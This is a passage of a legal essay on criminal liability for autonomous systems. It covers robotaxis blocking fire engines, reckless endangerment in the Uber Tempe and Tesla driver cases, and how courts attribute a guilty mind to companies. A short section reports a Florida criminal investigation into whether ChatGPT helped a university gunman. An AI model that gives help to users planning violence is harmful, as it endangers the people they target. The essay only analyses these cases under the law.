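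**The fleet manager** deliberately decides how many cars go out, where they may drive and how many assistants are on shift. According to Axios, Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A manager who accepts that ratio can foresee that someone will sometimes have to wait for an answer. But the manager does not know about this particular street or fire engine, and does not intend the car to hold it up, so would almost certainly be acquitted under the Police Act. A prosecutor under the Highways Act would have to argue that sending out the car was the deliberate act that caused the obstruction. That would stretch *Arrowsmith* a long way, because Arrowsmith was standing in the street in front of the crowd when it blocked the road.

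The position changes if the fire service phones the manager and asks for the company's cars to leave the area. Zoox's recall report mentions operational measures to keep its vehicles away from active fire scenes, so a manager may well be able to move them. A manager who can clear the street but decides to leave the cars there, knowing that they are holding up fire engines, is doing more than accepting a general risk.

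**The engineer** deliberately wrote or approved the rule that makes the car stop when it detects a siren, but meant it to keep the car out of the way. Unlike the rules in Coscia's trading program, this one had an effect its author did not want, in a situation the author may never have considered. Even if testing had shown that the rule sometimes blocked narrow streets, that would be evidence of a risk, not of intention. The obstruction offences also give the engineer no duty to repair the software once it is in use, though the employer may have such a duty under other laws. The engineer is very unlikely to be guilty unless they designed the cars to block fire engines, in which case the cars would be the engineer's instruments.

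**The company** put the car on the road, employs everyone involved except the passenger and can change the software, so its duties are the widest of the five. But a company can act wilfully only through attribution, the legal rule by which a person's state of mind counts as the company's. If none of its staff meant the car to obstruct anybody, there is no intent to attribute to the company. If a remote assistant did, the prosecution would still have to show that such a junior employee's state of mind counts as the company's.

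The company would be much easier to convict under the 2006 Act, provided a court accepts that the offence does not require proof of a state of mind. In English statutes "person" normally includes a company. The prosecution would have to show that the company, through its car, hindered the fire crew. The company might reply that the software's choice was not its own act, but that is a weak argument from a firm that sells journeys made by that software. The dispute would then be about reasonable excuse. A company that had tested the car extensively, staffed a helpline and released the car quickly would probably escape conviction for a first incident.

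### After somebody tells the remote assistant

Now suppose the constable presses the help button and tells the assistant that there is a fire round the corner and the car is blocking the engine. From then on, the assistant knows the relevant facts.

The law has long dealt with people who do something by accident and then choose not to undo it. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a motorist who was parking drove onto a constable's foot, perhaps by accident. When the constable told him to move, he switched off the engine and left the car there for a while. The High Court upheld his conviction for assault because keeping the car on the foot was a continuing act, and he formed the intention while it continued. Unlike Fagan, the remote assistant did not put the car where it is. The prosecution would therefore have to show that the assistant had a duty to act. It could rely on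 *Pittwood*, because the company pays the assistant to clear stuck cars and the assistant may be the only person able to do it.

If the assistant can release the car and decides not to, the case for wilful obstruction is strong. *Arrowsmith* expressly covers omissions that make an obstruction continue. The test for obstructing a police officer is harder to meet, but here the assistant knows that a constable is trying to move the car and that leaving it locked will stop him. *Johnson v Phillips* (1975) supports this conclusion. The High Court upheld a motorist's conviction for wilful obstruction after he refused a constable's instruction to reverse the wrong way along a one-way street so that ambulances could get through. Motive does not matter. An assistant who leaves the car in place to avoid spoiling the company's statistics is in the same position as Cox, who only wanted to ask a question.

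Most delays will not be like this. The Dallas employee did release the car, but Banda got manual control two minutes and eight seconds after the employee learned of the blockage, according to *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, on the car site Guessing Headlights. A court would want to know what happened in that time. The assistant may have been waiting for the software to respond, and nobody is guilty of failing to do the impossible. A short delay to verify the caller's identity would probably also count as a lawful excuse, since a stranger who claims to be a police officer and asks for a car to be unlocked could be a thief. An assistant who heard about a fire but thought the engine had room to pass would lack the intention to obstruct. The employee's phrase "a minor issue" could be evidence of that misunderstanding, or of indifference.

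An assistant can also cause an obstruction by giving bad advice. The Texas Tribune reported that one of Waymo's assistants wrongly told a car in Austin that it could pass a school bus, which it then did illegally. If similar advice sent a car into the path of a fire engine, the advice would be a deliberate human act, which the Highways Act prosecution of the manager lacked. But an assistant who had misread the screen would still not be guilty of wilful obstruction of the police.

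According to Axios, half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, although a more experienced team in the United States normally handles encounters with the police. A local prosecutor might have a sound case against an assistant abroad but no realistic way to bring them to court.

### Repeated reports and wilful blindness

Companies now hear about these incidents often. Elias said that officers in his department have written 31 internal reports, which a deputy chief collects and takes to meetings with the companies. Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, ranging from collisions to cars ignoring police directions. Leong's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026) reports that emergency service leaders told regulators the fleets, and Waymo's in particular, appeared to be "backsliding". Since July, the federal regulator's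 letter has made it hard for any US developer to deny having heard of the problem.

The best-documented warnings concern school buses. Austin's school district police issued 25 tickets to Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026, many of them for passing buses with their stop signs out. Assistant chief Travis Pickford told the Texas Tribune that the company must have known about the violations, because it paid every ticket on time. In November 2025 the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused. It updated its software that month, but the violations continued.

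These records prove only general knowledge, like that of the engineers whose car went through the neighbour's wall, and not that anybody knew about a particular car in a particular street. The doctrine of wilful blindness might seem to supply the missing knowledge, because it lets courts treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), a case about an unlicensed sex shop, Lord Bridge described a defendant who shuts his eyes to the obvious, or who asks no questions because he suspects the truth and does not want it confirmed. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

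Both tests require more than carelessness, and both concern a specific fact. A remote assistant who sees an alert marked "emergency vehicle blocked" and mutes it without opening it is wilfully blind to the blockage. So is a manager who hears that fire crews are calling about a certain street and tells staff to stop answering. A company that receives 31 reports, meets the fire department and updates its software is not wilfully blind, even if the update fails. The refusal to suspend operations in Austin was made with knowledge of the problem, so there is no need to rely on wilful blindness there.

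The doctrine also establishes only knowledge, while the police offence requires an intention to make the officer's job harder. Knowledge supports a finding of intention only if it meets the *Woollin* test of virtual certainty. A jury could probably find that the muted alert meets this test, but not a general pattern, because most journeys block nobody.

Prosecutors could also argue that "wilful" includes recklessness. In *R v Sheppard* (1980), which concerned parents whose child had died of malnutrition and hypothermia, the House of Lords held that a parent wilfully neglects a child by failing to get medical help while not caring whether the child needs it. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a company that does not care whether its cars block fire engines. But *Sheppard* was about a different statute, and courts have required intention in cases of obstructing the police.

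Repeated reports matter most to the defence of reasonable excuse under the 2006 Act. A company whose car stops across a street for the first time can argue that nobody anticipated it. After the tenth report of the same fault, the company needs a better explanation, such as a repair it had good reason to think would work, or evidence that withdrawing the cars would have been out of proportion to the danger. Local fire services can strengthen a later prosecution by sending the company each report in writing, with the date, place and length of the delay. California has addressed delay more directly, with fines for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

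## When does putting a risky system on the road or online count as reckless endangerment?

The fleet manager and the engineer whose vehicle blocked a fire engine would probably not be convicted of wilful obstruction, because they knew only that such blockages sometimes happen. That general knowledge matters more in a charge of reckless endangerment. A person commits this offence by consciously taking an unreasonable risk of killing or injuring someone else, and the prosecution need not show that anyone was hurt.

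### The offences

Many American states took the offence from section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*. Pennsylvania's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, uses the Code's formula and covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger". New York has a misdemeanour and a felony version. Scotland has a common-law crime, and England has several narrower offences.

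| Offence | What it forbids | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, s. 211.2 | Conduct that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury | Recklessness | One year in jail |
| New York Penal Law, s. 120.20 | Creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury | Recklessness | 364 days in jail |
| New York Penal Law, s. 120.25 | Creating a grave risk of death | Recklessness, with depraved indifference to human life | Seven years in prison |
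| Scotland: culpable and reckless conduct | Injuring people or exposing them to danger | Recklessness that amounts to indifference to the public's safety | No fixed maximum |
| England: Criminal Damage Act 1971, s. 1(2) | Damaging property | Intention or recklessness, about the damage and about endangering life | Life in prison |
| England: Road Traffic Act 1988, s. 22A | Causing anything to be on a road, without authority or reasonable cause, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person | Intention to do the act | Seven years in prison |
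| England: Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, s. 3 | Running a business in a way that exposes outsiders to avoidable risks | None | For a company, an unlimited fine |
| England: Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, s. 78 | Creating a risk of serious harm to the public, without reasonable excuse | Intention or recklessness | Ten years in prison |

Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* gives the wording of the New York misdemeanour. For the felony, the model jury direction in the New York State Courts' *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* requires a "grave and unjustifiable risk" of death. The felony also requires depraved indifference, which is hard to prove. In *People v Feingold* (2006), a man tried to kill himself by sealing his flat and turning on the gas, and a spark set off an explosion that wrecked neighbouring flats. New York's highest court treated depraved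 indifference as a distinct state of mind. It reduced his conviction to the misdemeanour because the trial judge had found him reckless but not depraved. A developer that had worked hard on safety and misjudged it would have a similar argument against the felony charge.

Scottish judges developed the crime of culpable and reckless conduct case by case. In *Quinn v Cunningham* (1956), the High Court of Justiciary required recklessness so serious that it amounted to indifference to the consequences for the public. The crime covers people who start something dangerous and let it spread, as in *MacPhail v Clark* (1983), where a farmer's burning straw sent smoke across a road and vehicles collided. It also covers suppliers. In *Khaliq v HM Advocate* (1984), the court allowed the prosecution of Glasgow shopkeepers who had sold children glue-sniffing kits, even though the children chose to inhale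 the fumes.

In England, the closest equivalent is the offence of public nuisance in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, although Parliament did not have driverless cars in mind. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act was meant for people who drop things from bridges or tamper with road signs. It covers causing anything to be on a road, which literally includes a robotaxi, but a company with permission to operate would plead lawful authority. The Health and Safety at Work Act is the easiest to use against a company. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a case under that Act, the prosecution did not need to show that bacteria from the museum's neglected cooling towers had reached anybody, because the possibility of danger was enough.

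### What makes a risk reckless

The *Model Penal Code* treats people as reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would act.

Awareness of the risk is often the easiest element to prove against developers. Engineers record failures to improve the software, and those records are good evidence of what somebody knew.

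No statute defines how large a substantial risk is, but the danger must be real. In *Commonwealth v Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not enough. By the same reasoning, a crash in a simulator endangers nobody, but a near miss on a public road may well count. A jury will tolerate more risk when there is a good reason for taking it. Most jurors would convict someone who played Russian roulette on a stranger, even if the gun had a thousand chambers and only one bullet.

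Whether a risk was justified depends on what the defendant hoped to gain, who would benefit, and whether there was a safer way to do it. A surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient is otherwise certain to die. The jury considers the circumstances the defendant knew about, but it decides for itself whether they justified the risk. So a chief executive's sincere belief that progress requires some casualties is no defence.

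Recklessness requires a gross departure from reasonable conduct, so ordinary bad judgement is not enough. Useful evidence of such a departure would include a company breaking its own safety rules, or launching with less testing than its competitors thought necessary.

### One failure rate, judged three ways

A company with a large fleet knows that its cars will hurt somebody, but not whom, where or when. That ignorance is much less of an obstacle to proving recklessness than to proving intention. The statutes require only danger to "another person", and someone who throws bricks from a roof into a busy street endangers whoever is below. Deciding which risk to measure is harder.

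In a hypothetical example, a company's driverless taxis make 40 million trips a year. The software causes one serious injury per 4 million trips, and human drivers on the same streets would cause one per 2 million.

| Basis of judgement | Risk of serious injury | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 4 million | Too small to be substantial |
| The whole fleet for a year | 10 injuries expected | Almost certain harm |
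| Compared with human drivers | 10 injuries instead of 20 | Half the usual risk |

If the crashes are independent of one another, the chance of a year without any serious injury is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

The company decided to launch a whole fleet, knowing roughly how many trips it would make. The defence would prefer to discuss the risk of a single trip, which does not match that decision. The annual total, which the prosecution would prefer, penalises size. By that measure, a rival whose software is ten times as dangerous but which makes only 100,000 trips a year would look much better than the safer company, because it would expect only one injury every four years.

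So the annual total helps show that the risk was substantial and that the company knew about it. It cannot show that the risk was unjustified, since by that test any large airline, hospital or carmaker would be guilty too. The comparison with human drivers belongs in the argument about justification.

### A known fault that nobody repairs

Now suppose the company's engineers find that four of the ten injuries happened because the software misreads lane closures at roadworks after dark. One per cent of trips, or 400,000 a year, pass such roadworks, so the risk on those trips is 1 in 100,000. Human drivers also do worse there, but would cause only one injury in 400,000 trips. The repair will take six months, but the company could tell its cars tomorrow to avoid these streets.

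The fault was there all along, so the company still expects ten injuries a year if it does nothing, and the fleet is still twice as safe as human drivers. The discovery most affects the element of justification. Before it, the company could have prevented the four injuries only by withdrawing the fleet, and the human drivers who replaced it would have caused twenty. Now it can prevent them by giving up one per cent of its trips, on which human drivers would cause one injury. The company's awareness is also more specific, since it knows what will go wrong and on which streets. If it keeps running those trips to protect a small part of its revenue, a jury could easily find a gross departure from law-abiding conduct.

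Delay also matters. The fault is expected to cause four serious injuries a year, so it has about a 7 per cent chance of causing at least one in the first week and an 86 per cent chance within six months.

American prosecutors took a case of this sort to a jury in 1980. Two years earlier, three teenagers had died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide. The relevant law had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, so the prosecution could rely only on Ford's failure to repair the car or warn its owners during that time. Ford had already announced a recall and argued that it had acted as fast as it could, and the jury acquitted the company.

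Waymo's problems with roadworks resemble the hypothetical fault. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). When California ordered its cars off the freeways in November, Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The recall proves that Waymo knew about the problem, but it is also evidence that the company tried to fix it, and a failed repair is much harder to prosecute than an ignored fault. A prosecutor would want to know whether tests after the recall had shown that the repair was inadequate, and who decided to keep using the freeways.

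### Can a fleet that is safer than human drivers be reckless?

Critics and defenders of driverless cars disagree about how much average safety should count. Defenders argue that a law-abiding person could hardly object to halving the number of injuries. An ordinary taxi firm sends out human drivers who would hurt twice as many people, and nobody calls that reckless. Prosecuting the safer company could also put passengers back into more dangerous cars. Waymo's safety record gives this argument some support. Perez (2026) reports in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record* that it is improving, though with caveats.

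On the other hand, criminal law does not normally let people offset the harm they do against the good they do. A surgeon who saves a hundred lives a year still commits a crime by driving home drunk. An overall average can also hide high risks in particular conditions. The hypothetical fleet is twice as safe as human drivers overall but four times as dangerous at night roadworks, and the people it injures there are mostly not the people it spares elsewhere. The human average is also an easy standard to beat, because it includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

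At launch, a company does not yet know how safe its fleet is. If human drivers cause one serious injury in 2 million trips, the company needs about 6 million trips without a serious injury to be 95 per cent confident that its software is safer. A start-up with only 100,000 such trips may turn out to be right that its software is safer, but a jury would judge the launch on what the company knew at the time.

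A fleet's good average safety record is a strong defence to a charge that the company should never have launched it, provided that the company had good evidence of the fleet's safety at launch. It is a weak defence to a charge about one fault that the company could have avoided cheaply, because the proper comparison is then with the same fleet without the fault.

### Uber in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Fortune (2019), Uber's test cars ran without their automated braking, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", and relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Uber's development decisions had contributed to the crash. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in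 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the board found that the software had not properly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also criticised the failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

These findings could support a case for recklessness but do not prove it. Uber had a reason to disable the braking, since a car that brakes hard unnecessarily is also dangerous. The harder questions would have been whether particular people at Uber realised how badly humans perform as the last safeguard, and whether they should have relied on a human for that role.

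No jury considered whether Uber was criminally liable for the death of a woman hit by its self-driving car in Tempe. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, took over the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 she announced that there was no basis for charging the company. Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). She may have doubted that anyone at Uber was aware of the risk, thought the risk justified, or seen no way to attribute an employee's state of mind to the company. In her letter, she said that the video of the crash probably gave an inaccurate picture of it and recommended that the police look for more evidence, according to KNAU's *Arizona Prosecutor Says Uber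 Not Criminally Liable in Crash* (2019).

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in a weaker position. According to Jones Day, police reported that she had been streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone, and footage showed her looking down seconds before the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had not used her phone before the collision. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). If she completed the probation, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

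In Arizona, endangerment is a lesser charge than negligent homicide, but it requires recklessness, which is a more blameworthy state of mind than criminal negligence. It is less serious because the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she had been aware of the risk. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in the Arizona State Law Journal, points out that the car detected Herzberg without alerting Vasquez, and questions whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. That argument would be more persuasive if Vasquez had been watching the road.

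### Drivers who rely on Tesla's software

Tesla's Autopilot software steers, accelerates and brakes the car, but Tesla tells drivers to stay fully attentive. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot on 29 December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. According to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*, his case is believed to have been the first American felony prosecution of a driver using such a system.

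Tesla driver Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him two years' probation. Gross negligence in California is easier to prove than recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, because it is enough that a reasonable person would have known of the danger. A driver who sincerely trusted Autopilot could therefore still be guilty. Legal experts saw the charges as a warning to other drivers, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

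Vasquez and Aziz Riad were both supervising software that someone else had designed, and both received probation. Uber paid Vasquez to watch the software, while Aziz Riad was an ordinary user. In December 2023, when a court ordered him to pay about $23,000 in restitution, Tesla was recalling more than 2 million cars to repair the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention (Fortune, 2023).

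In a newer case, Texas prosecutors charged Michael Butler with manslaughter in July 2026 after his Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76. Butler told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, while making a food delivery. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), the arrest affidavit says he changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 miles per hour, more than double the limit, and nobody touched the brake in the last minute. He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. Tesla says he overrode the software by flooring the accelerator, and court documents also describe an override seconds before the crash, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes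 into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so the prosecution must prove that Butler was aware of the risk. If he deliberately pressed the accelerator, the software hardly matters. But both accounts could be true, because an unconscious driver's foot can press a pedal. In that case, the prosecution would have to show that he was reckless earlier, perhaps in how he relied on the software or in driving despite some warning that he might pass out. Avila's family has sued Tesla for gross negligence, a civil claim that does not depend on the outcome of Butler's case.

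### Chatbots and violence

Endangerment offences protect people from death and injury, so they do not normally apply to an AI agent that steals data or money. Computer-misuse law has its own rules on recklessness for those cases. Endangerment is a more natural charge when a chatbot might help someone kill.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, whom his office identifies as the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. The shooting killed two people and wounded six others, according to Fortune (2026). Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

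The investigators are looking at whether the chatbot aided or abetted the shooting. That would be hard to prove, because aiding a crime normally requires intending that someone commit it, and probably no one at OpenAI wanted a shooting. An endangerment charge would require only that someone at the company consciously took an unreasonable risk that the chatbot would help a violent user. Florida's related offence of exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence carries a maximum sentence of 60 days in jail. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

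Like a robotaxi company, OpenAI has statistical knowledge of the danger. It has so many users that it can be sure some are planning violence, but it doesn't know which ones. The Glasgow shopkeepers in *Khaliq* knew much more, because they were selling glue kits to the children in front of them. A chatbot company would be closer to their position if its monitoring flagged a particular user as dangerous and the responsible employee decided to do nothing.

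ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reported on 3 December 2026 that a coalition of state and local prosecutors had urged AI companies to strengthen their safeguards against users who plan shootings. Like the federal regulator's letter to robotaxi developers, the request is evidence that the companies knew of the risk, so a prosecutor would focus on finding an affordable safeguard that a company had decided not to use.

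## When does a company have a guilty mind?

A company makes decisions only through the people who work for it. Before a court can call a company reckless for doing without a safeguard, it has to settle whose awareness of the risk counts as the company's. This matters less for strict liability offences. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that an employee who commits one at work can generally make the employer guilty too. For offences with a mental element, prosecutors need a rule of attribution, and these rules differ a good deal between countries.

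### The directing mind

On 26 September 1969, a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, Cheshire, offered Radiant washing powder at 2s. 11d., a shilling off the usual price. The discounted packets had sold out, and the evening before, an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price ones and told nobody. The store manager had written "All special offers O.K." in his checklist without looking at the shelf. A pensioner who could find only full-price packets complained to an inspector.

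Tesco had a defence under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords had to decide whether the store manager was another person or, in law, Tesco itself. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between him and the board. The Law Lords held that he was another person and allowed Tesco's appeal. They reasoned that only the few people who control a company act as the company.

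Six weeks later the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

Although *Tesco* was about a defence, courts took from it the general test for a company's mental element. The prosecution must show that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had the required state of mind. In practice this meant board members, and even they did not always qualify, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). For example, the Serious Fraud Office charged Barclays over payments to Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive the charges because even the bank's chief executive and finance director had lacked full discretion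 to act independently of the board on those deals. The executives who later stood trial were all acquitted.

The directing mind test favours large organisations. A mechanic who owns and runs a garage is plainly its directing mind. In a company with 50,000 staff, the people who know what is happening may work many levels below those whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### How *Meridian* relaxed the test

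The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian's chief investment officer had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board. New Zealand law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they held it.

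Lord Hoffmann held that the investment officer's knowledge was Meridian's. In his view, courts should work out whose act or knowledge Parliament meant to count for the statute in question, and need not look for one person who embodies the company for every purpose. If only the board's knowledge counted, a firm could avoid the duty by having directors who paid no attention. Barristers at Mountford Chambers summarise attribution as a matter of interpreting the rules, not of "metaphysics".

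English criminal courts have used this freedom sparingly. In *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), the technical manager of a paper mill had deliberately falsified its pollution records. The Court of Appeal quashed the company's conviction for intentionally making false entries because the manager was not the company's directing mind and the regulations did not call for a special rule. According to the practitioner guide Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025*, the High Court in the Barclays case accepted that the ordinary rules were very restrictive, perhaps disproportionately so for large companies, but noted that Parliament could always create further offences.

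### The senior-manager rule

Parliament went further and changed the rule of attribution. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* made companies liable for a list of economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, if a senior manager committed them. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed that provision and extended the same test to every offence in UK law from 29 June 2026.

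Under section 250, an organisation is guilty of any crime that one of its senior managers commits while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". A senior manager is "an individual" with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. Job titles do not matter. The government's notes to the 2023 Act mention finance chiefs, people in compliance and those with significant roles in human resources. Slaughter and May adds regional managers and heads of divisions.

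A company can be liable even if it did not give the manager permission to commit the crime. In the notes' example, a finance chief deliberately lies about the company's financial position. The company is liable because making statements about its finances is part of that person's job. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the notes to the 2026 Act take the same view, but no court has yet settled the limits.

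Companies also have reason to dislike the rule because good compliance procedures are no defence, and the prosecution need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May points out that a manager who diverts the company's own money could, in theory, make the company guilty of a fraud against itself. A prosecutor would have little reason to bring that case. By May 2026 prosecutors had not brought any proceedings under the 2023 version of the rule.

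The Northwich store manager would probably still not count as a senior manager, since one shop among several hundred is hardly a substantial part of Tesco, but the regional director might. The manager of a driverless taxi fleet is a stronger candidate. If the fire service asks that manager to clear a street and the manager deliberately leaves the cars there, the company now commits any obstruction offence the manager commits. Under the directing-mind test, the company might well have escaped liability. A remote assistant who does the same would still not make the company guilty under section 250.

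The rule widens the group of people whose crimes count, but one of them must still commit the whole offence. If one senior manager innocently arranges something unlawful, and another knows the fact that makes it unlawful but plays no part in arranging it, neither has committed an offence, so there is none to attribute to the company. A prosecutor also cannot combine an AI system's conduct with a manager's state of mind, unless the manager was using the system in a way that makes the conduct the manager's own.

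Accomplice liability does not make a company guilty of what an AI system does either. In English law, a manager who knowingly helps a dishonest employee commit an offence is guilty of that offence, so the company would be guilty too. A manager who helps an AI system is not an accomplice, because the system commits no offence. Even the offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud require someone to have committed the underlying crime.

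### Employees' crimes in the United States

American federal law can hold a company guilty even if the employee who committed the crime was not senior. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States*. The railroad's managers had broken a federal statute by secretly refunding part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company profits from such deals and can act only through its agents, so it should answer for what they know and intend.

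That statute expressly attributed agents' acts to the railroad, but federal courts later applied the principle to crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and means, at least in part, to benefit the company. In *United States v Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local tourism association. The appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though the agent's managers had told him not to take part in the boycott.

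The American rule is narrower than section 250 in one respect, because its requirement of benefit means that a manager who steals from the company does not make the company guilty. In most other ways the American rule is much wider, since a warehouse clerk's crime can count as much as a chief executive's.

A company's guilty mind still has to come from its employees, and American courts disagree about whether several employees can supply it together when none of them has it alone. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 and did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew all of it.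 The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

Critics think later readers made too much of this. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 law review article that the bank had been wilfully blind, so the court did not need to pool the employees' knowledge. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's state of mind by pooling what its employees knew. That was a civil case about false claims for payment, but the objection is stronger in criminal law, because pooling can convict a company of knowing something that nobody in it had put together.

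Pooling also works better for knowledge than for intention. One employee's knowledge of a fact and another's knowledge of a rule can together provide all the information needed to see that something is unlawful, but several people's innocent purposes do not combine into a guilty one. The court in *Bank of New England* still required proof that the bank's failure was wilful, which the jury could infer from its indifference to the reporting rules.

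### Australia's corporate culture rule

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 looks beyond individuals. Under section 12.3, a court attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecution can prove this in four ways:

- The board carried out the conduct with the required state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence.
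- A "high managerial agent", someone senior enough to represent the company's policy, did so. The company has a defence if it proves that it took due care to prevent this.
- The company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the part of it where the offence took place. The definition is meant to reach beyond written rules. A bank's handbook may forbid selling unsuitable loans while its managers sack anyone who misses a sales target that only unsuitable loans can meet. A jury could find that the bank's real policy was to meet the targets, even by selling unsuitable loans.

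Prosecutors have rarely relied on the rule. It is harder to prove a company's culture beyond reasonable doubt than to prove what one manager wrote in an email, and the boundary between a bad culture and poor management is unclear. The rule also covers only the mental element. Under section 12.2, a company is responsible for the conduct element when an employee, agent or officer carries it out.

### Could an AI agent count as an employee or manager?

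A company can give an AI agent work that a sales assistant or a head of department used to do. None of the four rules clearly treats the agent as taking that person's place.

In England, the directing mind must be "the natural person or persons" whom the law treats as the company, according to a Court of Appeal decision quoted by the Crown Prosecution Service. Section 250 also requires a human being, because it refers to "an individual". An AI system would not qualify even if it ran an entire division. Whoever decided to put it in charge probably would, since that is a decision about how to organise a substantial part of the business. The prosecution would then have to prove what that individual intended or knew, perhaps months before the harm.

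*Meridian* leaves slightly more room, because a court that asks whose knowledge a statute means to count could conceivably include facts held by the company's systems. But Lord Hoffmann was choosing among human beings, and so far judges have preferred to look for the human behind the program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. One party argued that the other had known the price was a mistake. The majority looked at the knowledge of the programmer who had written the trading software. That made sense for a program that followed fixed rules, but it is less helpful for a system that learns its own strategy.

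Under American law, a company can have a guilty mind only through an employee or agent. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary of judge-made rules, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent.

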